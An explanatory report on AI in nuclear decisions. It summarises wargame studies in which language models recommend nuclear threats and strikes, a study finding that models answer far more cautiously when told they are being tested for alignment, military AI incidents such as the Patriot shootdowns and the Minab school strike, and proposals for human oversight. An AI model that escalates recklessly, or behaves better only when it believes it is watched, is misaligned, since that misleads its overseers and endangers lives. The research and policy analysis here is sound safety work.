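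Gemini's answers were the most consistent, and 58% of them recommended no escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model.

The country the models were advising affected their answers more than urgent language did. In otherwise identical scenarios, the models chose a nuclear option on average in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference may reflect states' different nuclear policies rather than bias. Some answers, for example, cited China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

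Jensen and colleagues also added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. This raised the share of nuclear answers by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and four each for GPT and GLM, but the share did not change significantly for the other five models. The added sentences are closer to the wording of Payne's deadline scenarios than to a deadline, and their effect was much smaller than the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour during the tournament.

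### Reasoning in Japanese

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a much starker choice. Two invented countries, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource, and only Alpha has nuclear weapons. After nine scripted rounds of escalation, the model chooses Alpha's last move. A nuclear launch destroys Beta and wins immediately, and Beta cannot retaliate. In the prompt, Alpha's leaders expect to win, and there is no mention of civilians or morality.

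In one version, Alpha was already winning and had no need to launch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40% of 30 runs in English, but in none of 30 runs in Japanese. When the two countries were level, it launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. When Alpha would otherwise lose, the rates were 97% and 90%. Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese when Alpha was ahead. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

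Touchent then told Claude Sonnet explicitly which language to reason in, using the version where Alpha was ahead.

| Language of the prompt | Language of the reasoning | Launches |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 93% |
| Japanese | English | 80% |
| English | Japanese | 37% |
| Japanese | Japanese | 7% |

The language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the question. Touchent suggests that Japanese text about nuclear weapons focuses more on victims, and that models learn this in training. Claude did use more moral vocabulary in Japanese, but the word for Hiroshima appeared only once in 8,646 answers from all the models. Another Claude model translated the prompts, so small differences in wording may have contributed to the main result. Those differences cannot explain the fall from 93% to 37%, because both conditions used the same English prompt.

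Claude launched in 40% of English runs without the instruction to reason in English, and in 93% with it. Asking for fuller analysis therefore seems to have made the model more aggressive, perhaps because the analysis focused on how to win. This is one small test of one model, but it is evidence against the idea that giving software longer to reason will reliably make it more cautious.

### Why the rates differ so much

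GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, so differences between models cannot explain the spread in its results.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a real country, one question at a time | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, open-ended | Lead an invented country over many turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, with a final turn and higher stakes | 100% of games |
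| Touchent | Choose the last move against an enemy that could not retaliate | 93% to 100% of runs |

Payne's percentages count actions scored 450 or higher, including the threats to destroy cities.

Some of the spread comes from how nuclear use is counted. A player with a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each move has a 33% chance of doing so at least once in 20 moves. In the tournament, the models made about 650 moves. Payne counted 28 that scored 450 or higher and had a later turn in which the opponent could respond. Even if every player's final move also scored that high, such moves would make up only about 11% of the total.

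The rules for winning affect the results even more. In Touchent's game, launching guaranteed victory and carried no penalty, so a model that launched when Alpha was losing was following its instructions. Payne's scoring rewarded the more forceful side. GPT-5.2 held back in its open-ended games against other models and lost every one. A model errs toward aggression when it uses more force than the evidence justifies. Force was often the right way to win these games, so a high rate of nuclear use does not measure how often the models made that error. Jensen and colleagues did not score the answers.

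The options also differed, as a player in the tournament could choose among several sizes of nuclear attack, whereas Jensen and colleagues offered only one option for nuclear use. They also reran some escalation prompts with "None of the above" added, and the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Most of the alternatives the models proposed combined options already on the list or added conditions to them. In Weiner's survey, people were also more likely to decline a launch when declining was a listed option.

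Invented countries make it easier to control what a model knows, but they remove the history and commitments that might restrain it. Real names bring in other associations. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, an informal test on a personal blog, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to launch a conventional strike on a missile battery about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, if the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attacked in none of 32 runs when the enemy was American, 21 when it was fictional and 27 when it was Chinese. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern.

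### Newer models and attempts to restrain them

A model may also behave differently when it is told it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a full-scale war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average score fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when the prompt began by saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values, and scores fell for all 20 models. The questions did not concern nuclear weapons, but a military that relied on openly labelled safety tests could easily overestimate how cautious a model would be in use.

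The same sensitivity makes it possible to restrain models by changing their instructions. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the wargame by Rivera and colleagues with a small model from the French company Mistral. They gave each action an escalation score and tried several changes, running the game ten times for each.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
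|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Telling the model to plan for unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Making its word choices less random | 3.33 | 48% |
| Telling it to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The last instruction also eliminated nuclear attacks, which were already rare. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results do show that a simple instruction can have a large effect. But the score measured only how forceful the actions were, so a model that gave way to every threat would have done very well. Less random answers are not necessarily better either. A useful adviser has to recognise when restraint would be a mistake, and this experiment could not measure that.

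Researchers still disagree about where the aggression comes from. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries, and argued that the cause was unknown. It could be the models' training, the rules of the game, or the many Cold War texts in which strategists discuss nuclear strikes as ordinary options. To distinguish these, researchers would have to change the rules and the model one at a time.

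### Would any leader listen to a chatbot?

AI Frontiers objects that these experiments study a situation that will not arise, because political leaders are too sure of themselves to hand over the most important decision of their lives or to follow a machine against their own judgement. It adds that armed forces have less need for AI in planning nuclear strikes than in conventional war, because nuclear targets are usually large and chosen in advance.

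The researchers mostly agree that AI should not make nuclear decisions. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) says so, and Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make them. Lowther and McGiffin did propose letting AI select and carry out a response, but from choices the president had made beforehand.

The objection is convincing about handing over the launch decision, but less so about advice. If software has already influenced a leader's judgement, the leader can follow it without going against that judgement. Most of the people in Tao's experiment who struck first after reading a false risk assessment probably believed they were deciding for themselves. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI can make nuclear war more likely by worsening human blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding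 leaders with information. AI Frontiers itself warns that AI could cause leaders to misjudge an opponent.

The most worrying results for an adviser are the frequent nuclear threats and the unstable answers, not the wars in the tournament. An aide who asks a model for options might get a nuclear threat on one attempt and a diplomatic proposal on the next. Asking five times and showing the president all the answers would reveal the disagreement. But five matching answers would not be five independent opinions, because they would all come from the same model, just as several programs reading one faulty sensor do not confirm each other.

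None of these experiments had a person make the final decision after reading a model's advice. Researchers could repeat Tao's experiment with assessments written by real models instead of by Tao. They could then measure how often the advice was wrong, how often people noticed, and whether more time helped.

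## What military AI systems in use show about speed and checking

Officers at war already make final decisions after reading a machine's advice, a situation that the experiments with language models did not include. Nearly all the evidence about it comes from conventional weapons. Governments disclose little about the software in their nuclear forces, and much of what they do disclose is planned rather than in use.

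### What is known about nuclear warning and command

The table shows what was publicly known about the United States in late 2026. Its sources are Agahi, remarks by Scharre and Depp, and the workshop that the Federation of American Scientists summarised.

| Use of software | Status |
|---|---|
| Detecting and tracking possible missile launches | In use and partly automated; people interpret the results |
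| Combining data for early warning | Older, rule-based software in use |
| Protecting nuclear command networks from hackers | Some AI on the way in |
| Removing false missile tracks | Machine-learning software in development in 2024 |
| Finding connections between satellite, radar and intelligence data | Plans announced in September 2026 |

The plans in the last row come from the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology for military use. It wants software that combines these sources and finds links that analysts might miss. That software would have to do assessment as well as detection, and there are far fewer examples of assessment for it to learn from.

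The software for removing false tracks is more modest and closer to what Chambers and colleagues recommended. It is meant to help operators rule out false alarms sooner and concentrate on credible threats, but it could also discard a real missile.

General Cotton wanted AI to speed up decisions at Strategic Command, but he also said in 2024 that the military must never let AI make them. A system could meet both conditions whether it left the president two minutes to think or fifteen.

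Less is known publicly about Russia and China. Russian commanders have talked about using AI in the robots that guard missile bases, and Russia's nuclear torpedo has to steer itself over long distances because radio hardly penetrates deep water. Neither of these uses involves judging whether an attack is under way. Chinese military writers expect AI to help commanders decide faster than their opponents. China is still building its warning system and could design modern software into it from the start, but there is no public evidence that it has. The lack of evidence is weak reassurance, since the Soviet Perimeter system had been on duty for eight years before Blair brought it to public attention.

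### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose radar and software classify approaching objects. It can fire by itself or wait for an operator. In 2003 its software followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, but its operators still had to decide quickly whether to trust a machine's classification. During the invasion of Iraq that year, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft within eleven days.

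The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. According to the British board of inquiry, the software classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, and got no valid reply, probably because of a fault aboard the Tornado. They had about a minute to decide, believed they were under attack, and fired, killing both airmen.

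A human had approved the shot, but with very little independent information. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. Training had focused on recognising generic threats, with little on spotting false alarms. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed if the crew had held fire slightly longer than they thought they could.

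Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired a missile at the radar and damaged it, but nobody was hurt.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed the pilot, after the system misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, the launchers were on standby, which should have left time for a human decision. An officer ordered the crew to make them ready, apparently as a precaution. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the crew made the launchers ready, without anyone having decided to launch.

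The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance in 2005. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, and Iraq had made nine ballistic missile attacks within the Patriots' reach. If the software had mistaken one flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would have reported about ten false missiles, more than the nine real attacks. This is the same false-alarm problem described in the probability section, but in a conventional war. The board found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. It recommended more human oversight.

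The board also judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles, so slower operation would have weakened that defense. In 1991, a software timing error had stopped a Patriot battery from engaging an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. A crew protecting troops from short-range missiles can't wait ten minutes for someone else to confirm a target. But in the Tornado case, a rule that made sense for heavy missile attacks led the crew to fire at a single ambiguous object.

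### AI targeting in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. In its part of the campaign, the US military used the Maven Smart System, a planning program made by Palantir. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, traces the program to a 2017 project that used computer vision to search drone footage for militants. Palantir later extended it to combine radar, satellite images, intercepted communications and other data, and Anthropic's language model Claude was added in late 2024. Officers could use the program to list targets of a particular type, rank them, and get suggestions for which unit and weapon to use. After a strike, it could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

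The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said Maven replaced "eight or nine systems" with one display. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign as head of US Central Command, said that the tools cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision.

According to the White House, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about one every four minutes. This rate doesn't show how long officers had to check each target, because many people worked in parallel and had prepared many of the targets long before the war. The number of reviewers is not public, but a hypothetical example shows how a longer target list can reduce the time for checking. If 50 analysts work for 12 hours on a list of 1,000 targets, they have 36 minutes for each. If software helps planners expand the list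 to 3,000 and the deadline stays the same, the same analysts have 12 minutes for each.

Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, told a newspaper that approval could become "a mere formality" if officers simply relied on the machine. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses similarly told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control. These fears are reasonable, but the worst known mistake of the campaign happened somewhat differently.

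### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. Agahi gives a lower count of more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. By early 2016 it had its own entrances and a wall separating it from the base, and by 2017 it had an outdoor play area, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report. One person familiar with the strike said the building was on the target list as a factory. Another did not know whether the missile had missed a nearby arms depot or officials had mistaken the school for the depot. A preliminary military investigation concluded that the United States was responsible.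 Central Command had used coordinates based on old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a source in Ynet's *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike*.

Several independent sources could have identified the school. Online maps labelled it, it had its own website, and its murals were visible from space. The military had also noticed the change. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had flagged it in 2019, but in a tool not connected to the target database. The officers who rejected the false alarm of November 1979 could see the contradictory sensor data on a separate display, but in 2026 the contradictory evidence never reached the people approving strikes, even though a program was meant to show them everything in one place.

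The platform that officers used to develop targets contained alerts telling them to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed the alerts. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency", to provide enough targets for the start of the war, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

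Humans were supposed to approve every target. Legal advisers review each one and a three-star commander usually signs it off, but it is not publicly known who approved the school. Reviewers also had more than seconds to check it. Fixed targets like the school normally get another human review 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). A reviewer who noticed something odd could ask for software to compare old and new satellite images, though it is unclear whether anyone did. The United States was not under attack when it planned the strike, and the haste came from its own timetable.

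AI's role is less certain. Maven suggested targets, supplied coordinates and set priorities before the war, but no public evidence shows that it selected the school. A former senior defence official told the Post that the site was probably already on a target list, because the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. But Klare writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school was added to an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. The accounts are compatible if Maven took an old entry from the database and ranked it for attack.

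Albergotti's headline is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. The article relied mostly on former officials and people who knew only part of the campaign, and it appeared months before CNN reported the bypassed alerts. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI may amplify failures it did not create. That seems to fit Minab better, because the database was wrong before anyone ran Maven, and getting from database to missile faster left fewer chances to catch the error. Lawfare blames how the Defense Department selects targets, whatever software it uses. ProPublica reported that the department had also ended a programme for reducing civilian harm in 2025.

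Most of this still comes from anonymous sources. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, but by July the Pentagon had not released them or ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One official said that the investigation replaced the review, and that the failures went back years.

### How far this carries over to nuclear decisions

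The crew in the Tornado case had about a minute to decide whether they were under attack, a problem much like that of officers judging a nuclear warning. The Minab case is closer to the slow clock, on which leaders and planners choose among options that others have prepared. Nuclear planners also rely on target lists built years in advance, and a president could not check the entries during a crisis.

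A president considering a nuclear strike would not have a thousand approvals to work through, so the volume of decisions would be less likely to use up the time for checking. But duty officers lower in the chain of command judge doubtful signals far more often than presidents do, and could easily get used to accepting whatever the software concludes.

Nuclear warning also has stronger checks. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had one radar and an unanswered electronic query, whereas American nuclear procedures look for confirmation from a different kind of sensor. No database entry could make a radar detect missiles. But Minab shows that a required check can still be skipped. Knight-Boyle worries that a president might take the same kind of shortcut by ordering a launch before the radar data arrive, though the president would have more excuse for it.

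Centralising the nuclear decision can help or hurt. Giving one president more time is easier than slowing down thousands of targeting decisions, and senior advisers would give a nuclear order far more attention than any single target in Iran received. But a mistake in the one assessment they all receive would affect the whole decision.

### Learning to recognise an attack that has never happened

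Engineers building nuclear warning software have no recording of a large nuclear attack to work from, a problem that neither conventional system had to the same extent. They have plenty of data on missile launches, since governments test missiles regularly and recent wars have added many real attacks with conventional warheads. But a large nuclear attack might begin with sabotage, jamming or cyberattacks on the sensors that the software relies on.

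This makes one kind of error much harder to measure than the other. Suppose engineers want to be 95% confident that a program misses fewer than 1% of attacks. It would have to detect about 300 independent attacks without a failure, because a program that missed 1% would still have a 5% chance of passing:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The engineers would have to simulate all 300, and they would learn only how well the program detects the kinds of attack they had imagined.

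False alarms are easier to study than missed attacks because they can be counted on ordinary days. If false alarms occur at random at a steady rate, three years without one would give 95% confidence that the average was below one a year (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). But three years of ordinary days would not show how the program behaves in a crisis, when more forces are moving and an enemy may be trying to confuse it. Designers who can measure false alarms but not missed attacks may also produce software that raises few false alarms partly because it ignores things it should report.

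Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Post that "feeding current and accurate data into your model is your biggest challenge". Somebody could have found accurate data in the Minab case, but the most important examples a model would need for a nuclear attack don't exist.

### The case for AI in warning

Scharre and Depp argued in 2024 that AI offers opportunities as well as risks for nuclear command. Agahi argues that, besides saving decision time, AI could help when analysts have too much data to process during a crisis.

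The Minab strike gives this argument some support. A surveillance tool detected the changes at the school, but people failed to connect it to the database. The targeting platform warned that its intelligence was old, but people overrode it. This was the reverse of the automation bias in Tao's experiment, where participants trusted a machine that was wrong. Albergotti adds that AI could have compared the satellite images more closely than the analysts did, or searched the internet and found the school.

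It is hard to know whether it would have done so. In figures published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Military Times. The technology has improved greatly since then, and comparing two photographs of the same building is a different task from identifying an unknown vehicle. Software could at least have kept any target whose entry was more than, say, two years old off the strike list until someone had checked the entry. Commanders in a hurry would have had to be prevented from switching that rule off.

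The equivalent for nuclear warning would be software that looks for reasons to doubt an alarm. It could show officers which sensors had recently failed, when engineers last tested them, and which readings conflicted with the alarm. Officers could still see the original data, and the software would play no part in orders to start engines or ready missiles. Shanahan told Albergotti that military users might rely too heavily on machine outputs and cut short "critical human review". Software designed to find reasons for doubt would carry less of that risk, although officers might start to assume that an alarm was genuine whenever the software found none.

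The Space Force could test such software without giving it any authority by running it alongside the existing system for several years and replaying surviving data from older false alarms. Engineers could then compare how long each system took to explain an alarm and check how often the new one dismissed a real missile launch.

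## Procedures that add time before a nuclear decision

Software that finds reasons to doubt an alarm helps little once the president has ordered a launch. A confirmation window would delay the order for a fixed minimum period, and the order would take effect only if people checked and reaffirmed it. Other proposals to slow the decision include keeping missiles on lower alert and requiring a second official's consent.

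### From a human in the loop to a minimum time

The most specific proposal for a minimum delay concerns conventional weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* calls for at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack itself. In its example, a naval officer's screen identifies an enemy boat with 94% confidence. She approves the strike after reading the figure, but has no time to consider what else the boat might be, so she is in the loop "in name only".

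A rule requiring a human in the loop specifies who must approve a decision. A confirmation window also sets how much time that person must have, and a well-designed one would specify what they must review. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, calls the human in the loop necessary but "clearly insufficient". The Nuclear Threat Initiative, in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, asks what human control would mean if leaders depended on AI-written assessments or needed AI just to keep up.

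Americans for Responsible Innovation bases the five-second rule largely on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers needed at least about three seconds to grasp their situation, and their understanding kept improving up to about seven. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to defences that shoot down incoming rockets and shells. According to the article, the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry's figure was about a minute. If the inquiry was right, the crew had far more than five seconds and still fired, because they had no better information to consider in that time.

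Proposals for nuclear weapons have been less exact. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists. One participant argued that slow responses through diplomats and other human channels can calm a crisis. The paper recommends avoiding systems that "automatically compress deliberation in crises", but sets no minimum time. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for turning the principle of human launch authority into "operational safeguards". A confirmation window could be one such safeguard, but no nuclear-armed state has publicly adopted one.

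### What a working rule would have to say

The table sketches one possible rule. The details are illustrative, and each of them involves a choice that a government could make differently.

| What the rule must state | First use of nuclear weapons | Response to a missile warning |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | The president's provisional order | The president's provisional order |
| How long it runs | Six hours | Ten minutes |
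| Who must reaffirm | The president and a second civilian | The president |
| What new evidence they must see | Updated intelligence, any message from the opponent and the best case against the strike | A report from a second kind of sensor and a list of known sensor faults |
| Who may waive it | The president and the second civilian together | Nobody, but it ends early if officers confirm a nuclear explosion |
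| What happens if communications fail | The order lapses | The order lapses and the next surviving leader decides |

Starting the ten-minute period at the first alarm would add less delay, but the period might end while aides were still trying to reach the president. Faster detection software would also start the period sooner without giving anyone longer to think. Starting it at the provisional order guarantees the full ten minutes.

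A president who sees no new evidence will probably repeat the first decision. In Blair's timeline of a Russian attack, radars confirm the missiles between 10 and 15 minutes after launch. If the president gave a provisional order at minute 10, a two-minute window could close before the radar report arrived, while a ten-minute window would include it. The window's length should therefore depend mainly on when new evidence will arrive. The five-second rule is instead based on how quickly people can take in a situation.

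A confirmation can also become routine. Presidents would seldom face one, but their staff would rehearse it, and staff would learn to treat the window as a formality if every exercise ended with the president reaffirming the order. Exercises should include cases where the new evidence contradicts the warning, much like the training on AI failures discussed earlier. Examiners could then count how often people changed their minds when they should have, because the window only adds delay if nobody ever does.

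The waiver is another weak point. Commanders reportedly bypassed alerts about old intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab because they were in a hurry. If one person could waive a nuclear window, they would be most likely to do so in the kind of crisis it was designed for.

### Fitting ten minutes into fifteen

In the illustrative calculation at the start, a president had 15 minutes to decide about a land-based missile and none for a submarine missile. A ten-minute window changes these figures as follows:

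Land-based missile: 15 − 10 = 5 minutes

Submarine missile: 0 − 10 = 10 minutes too few

The president would have to reach a provisional decision in the remaining five minutes of the longer flight, and may not have even that long. According to The Japan Times (2017), Blair thought a president would have at most 10 minutes to decide whether to fire the land-based missiles, so the ten-minute window would take up all of that time. Blair's later timeline left only seven minutes, which is too short for the window.

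A window also can't lengthen a missile's flight, so it helps only a president who would otherwise act early. If false alarms take five minutes to explain on average, then under the formula for the race between checking and deciding, 37% of them remain unresolved after five minutes and 5% after fifteen. A president inclined to launch after five minutes would therefore learn of most errors during the window. A president who would have used all fifteen minutes anyway gains nothing and has to make a provisional choice sooner.

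The useful time to prepare for a submarine attack is before the alarm. Chambers and colleagues recommend better detection of an adversary's preparations, so that officials can begin reviewing options before any launch. They also suggest a crisis handbook and more training for the president's advisers. These measures would not make a false alarm easier to disprove within seconds, but the president would be less likely to hear the options for the first time during one.

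First use is much easier to delay, because usually no missile is on its way. If leaders have two days to decide how to respond to a losing battle, a six-hour window takes up an eighth of that time. Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at Strategic Command, said in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Human Biases Behind Nuclear Decisions* that procedures could at least require wide consultation before the United States used nuclear weapons first. Post sees "little benefit to sole presidential authority" when a decision isn't urgent.

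The exception is a strike on enemy weapons that seem about to fire. With a six-hour delay, a leader could lose the chance to destroy them, and Chambers and colleagues count that chance among the benefits of being able to act promptly. But such a strike depends on judging what the enemy intends, and a leader who struck after mistaking a defensive alert for preparations to attack would start a nuclear war.

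A false alarm also makes it difficult to define first use. A president who launched in response to one would believe the enemy had fired first, but would be starting a nuclear war. A rule that applied only when the president intended to strike first would not cover this case, so the rule would have to count every launch before a confirmed nuclear explosion as first use. With a six-hour window, that would amount to giving up launch on warning.

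### Giving up launch on warning

Critics of launch on warning want presidents to wait and find out whether an alarm is false. In a document published by the National Security Archive, a critic within the Carter administration accepted that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes but said that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". The main evidence for waiting comes from cases such as the false radar report of October 1979, when it was the only check available. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) calls on states to abandon launch on warning and extend decision time.

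Current American policy already permits the president to wait, as Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, but it doesn't prevent a frightened president from launching. A promise to wait may not prevent a launch either if the missiles remain ready to fire, because the president can break it.

Congress has been reluctant to go further. The House of Representatives wanted the study by Chambers and colleagues to examine a smaller role for launch under attack. After negotiations with the Senate, the study's subject became decision time more generally.

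### Ordering a launch now and carrying it out later

James Winnefeld, a retired admiral and former commander of NORAD, wanted the president to have an option between firing at once and doing nothing. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019), he proposed letting the president order a response that would begin a few hours later. Bombers would take off immediately, while submarines and any surviving land-based missiles waited. The president could cancel the order if the warning turned out to be false, or change it as more information arrived.

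| President's choice | If the attack is real | If the warning is false |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | The United States retaliates | The United States starts a nuclear war |
| Do nothing | The United States may fail to retaliate | The alarm is a close call |
| Order a delayed launch | Retaliation goes ahead even if the president dies | The president cancels the order |

Like the Soviet Perimeter system, the proposal would reduce the pressure to rush, but under the proposal a person would already have given the order. Winnefeld's evidence is his own experience of many exercises, in which it seemed highly likely that a president would be uncertain during the crucial minutes.

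A delayed launch order goes ahead unless somebody cancels it, while an order under a confirmation window lapses unless somebody reaffirms it. If communications fail after a false alarm, the delayed order starts a war and the confirmation window prevents one. If they fail during a real attack, the delayed order ensures retaliation, which the confirmation window may prevent.

Winnefeld considered such a disaster extremely unlikely because it would require a false warning, a launch order, and then the loss of either the command system or the president with no successor available. That is probably right in calm periods. But during a conventional war, cyberattacks might both create a false warning and cut communications, so these events would not be independent.

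The risk also depends on which presidents would use the option. Suppose that false alarms reach 100 presidents, of whom ten would launch at once and 90 would wait. If the ten choose a delayed launch instead, and 5% of delayed orders cannot be canceled, the expected number of mistaken wars falls from ten to 0.5. But if the ten still launch at once, and 40 of the other 90 choose a delayed launch instead of waiting, the number rises to 12. Researchers could study this by adding a delayed launch option to a simulation such as the Nuclear Biscuit.

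Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to adopt the idea because it might weaken deterrence and worry allies. Winnefeld expected the objection that bombers already provide a recallable option. He replied that bombers carry only a small part of the arsenal, are seldom on alert, and might not survive or remain in contact.

### Lowering alert levels

Lowering alert levels adds time by making a quick launch physically difficult. For instance, a state might store warheads away from their missiles, so that crews would need hours or days to prepare them. This is more reliable than a policy of waiting because no president could undo it in a moment of panic. China keeps most of its warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, which shows that a nuclear state can operate this way, but not how well the arrangement would work in a severe crisis.

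According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, taking missiles off alert adds no decision time and only deprives the president of an option. This is true of missiles in silos, which would be just as vulnerable and could no longer be launched before an attack hit them. But this leaves out the benefit in a false alarm, when the president could not make the irreversible mistake of launching them, however little time there seemed to be.

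If these procedures failed, it would usually be in a crisis, when each side might rush to make its forces ready to launch again. If both sides need 24 hours and one starts 12 hours before the other, then for half a day only that side could launch quickly, and the other might fear an attack before its own missiles were ready. Each side could also mistake the other's precautions for preparations for war. The danger is smaller if both sides keep submarines at sea throughout, because neither then depends on the missiles it is preparing.

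### A second official's consent

Requiring a second person to agree adds time mainly because someone has to reach and brief them. The larger purpose is to let that person stop a bad order. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, points out that two-person rules are standard almost everywhere else in handling nuclear weapons.

Several states may already require more than one senior official to authorise a nuclear strike. In Russia, at least two of the three officials with nuclear briefcases reportedly have to authorise a strike, though it is unclear whether the president must be one of them. Israel may require the prime minister and the defence minister to agree, or another minister to take part if one person holds both posts. In China, the heads of two committees are supposed to act together, but one person leads both, so the rule provides no check in practice.

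Wellerstein reviews several American proposals:

- In 1972, Representative Ron Dellums proposed that Congress authorise any first use of nuclear weapons.
- Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists proposed in 1975 that first use should need a majority vote from a committee of about a dozen congressional leaders.
- Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter proposed that the next two people in the presidential line of succession should have to consent to any launch.
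- Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that the attorney general should confirm that an order was legal.

A large group would be hard to assemble and might argue past any deadline. Members of Congress are not reliably more cautious than presidents, as Kennedy found when he briefed them on Cuba. A small group is easier to reach but more likely to fall into groupthink, in which members talk one another into agreement. Wellerstein thinks research on group decisions, which could test these tradeoffs, deserves more attention in nuclear policy.

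Gronlund, Wright and Fetter would let the president act alone if the other two could not be reached in time. If aides had a 90% chance of reaching each person within the deadline, independently of the other, they would reach both 81% of the time, and the president would decide alone in the remaining 19% of cases. This exception makes it harder for an enemy to block retaliation by killing one of the three, but it also gives an impatient president a reason to make little effort to reach the others.

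A second official may make the same mistake as the president if both rely on the same assessment. Suppose the second official would stop half of mistaken launches after seeing independent evidence, but none after reading the same false assessment as the president. If 80% of mistakes come from a shared assessment, the second official stops only one mistaken launch in ten. Requiring a second person's consent therefore works much better when that person has a separate source of information.

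A reform that limits someone's power usually needs that person's acceptance. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) observes that commanders welcome protection against forged orders but resist checks on their own orders. According to Dumbacher, 61% of Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to use nuclear weapons, yet few members of Congress have signed on to bills to restrict first strikes. She still considers limits on first strikes more feasible than changes to retaliation.

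### An assessment that AI has not touched

Keeping AI away from the launch mechanism would stop software from firing a weapon, but the software could still mislead the person who makes the decision. Kimball wants warning software physically disconnected from launch authority and no AI used to choose nuclear targets. An assessment channel without AI would add a separate group of officers who would work from the original sensor data and report to the president without seeing the software's conclusion. This would save time that the president might otherwise spend deciding whether to trust the software. If the two assessments disagreed, a rule could require the president to wait for another sensor report.

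The best evidence for keeping a separate channel of direct sensor data comes from November 1979, when officers rejected a false attack warning because they could still see such data. The channel would fail if its officers unknowingly came to depend on the same software as the rest of the warning system. For example, a radar track that looks raw might already have passed through a program that removed data it classified as noise. To rule this out, the military would have to trace every step from sensor to display, which could be difficult. According to Kimball, the head of Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission.

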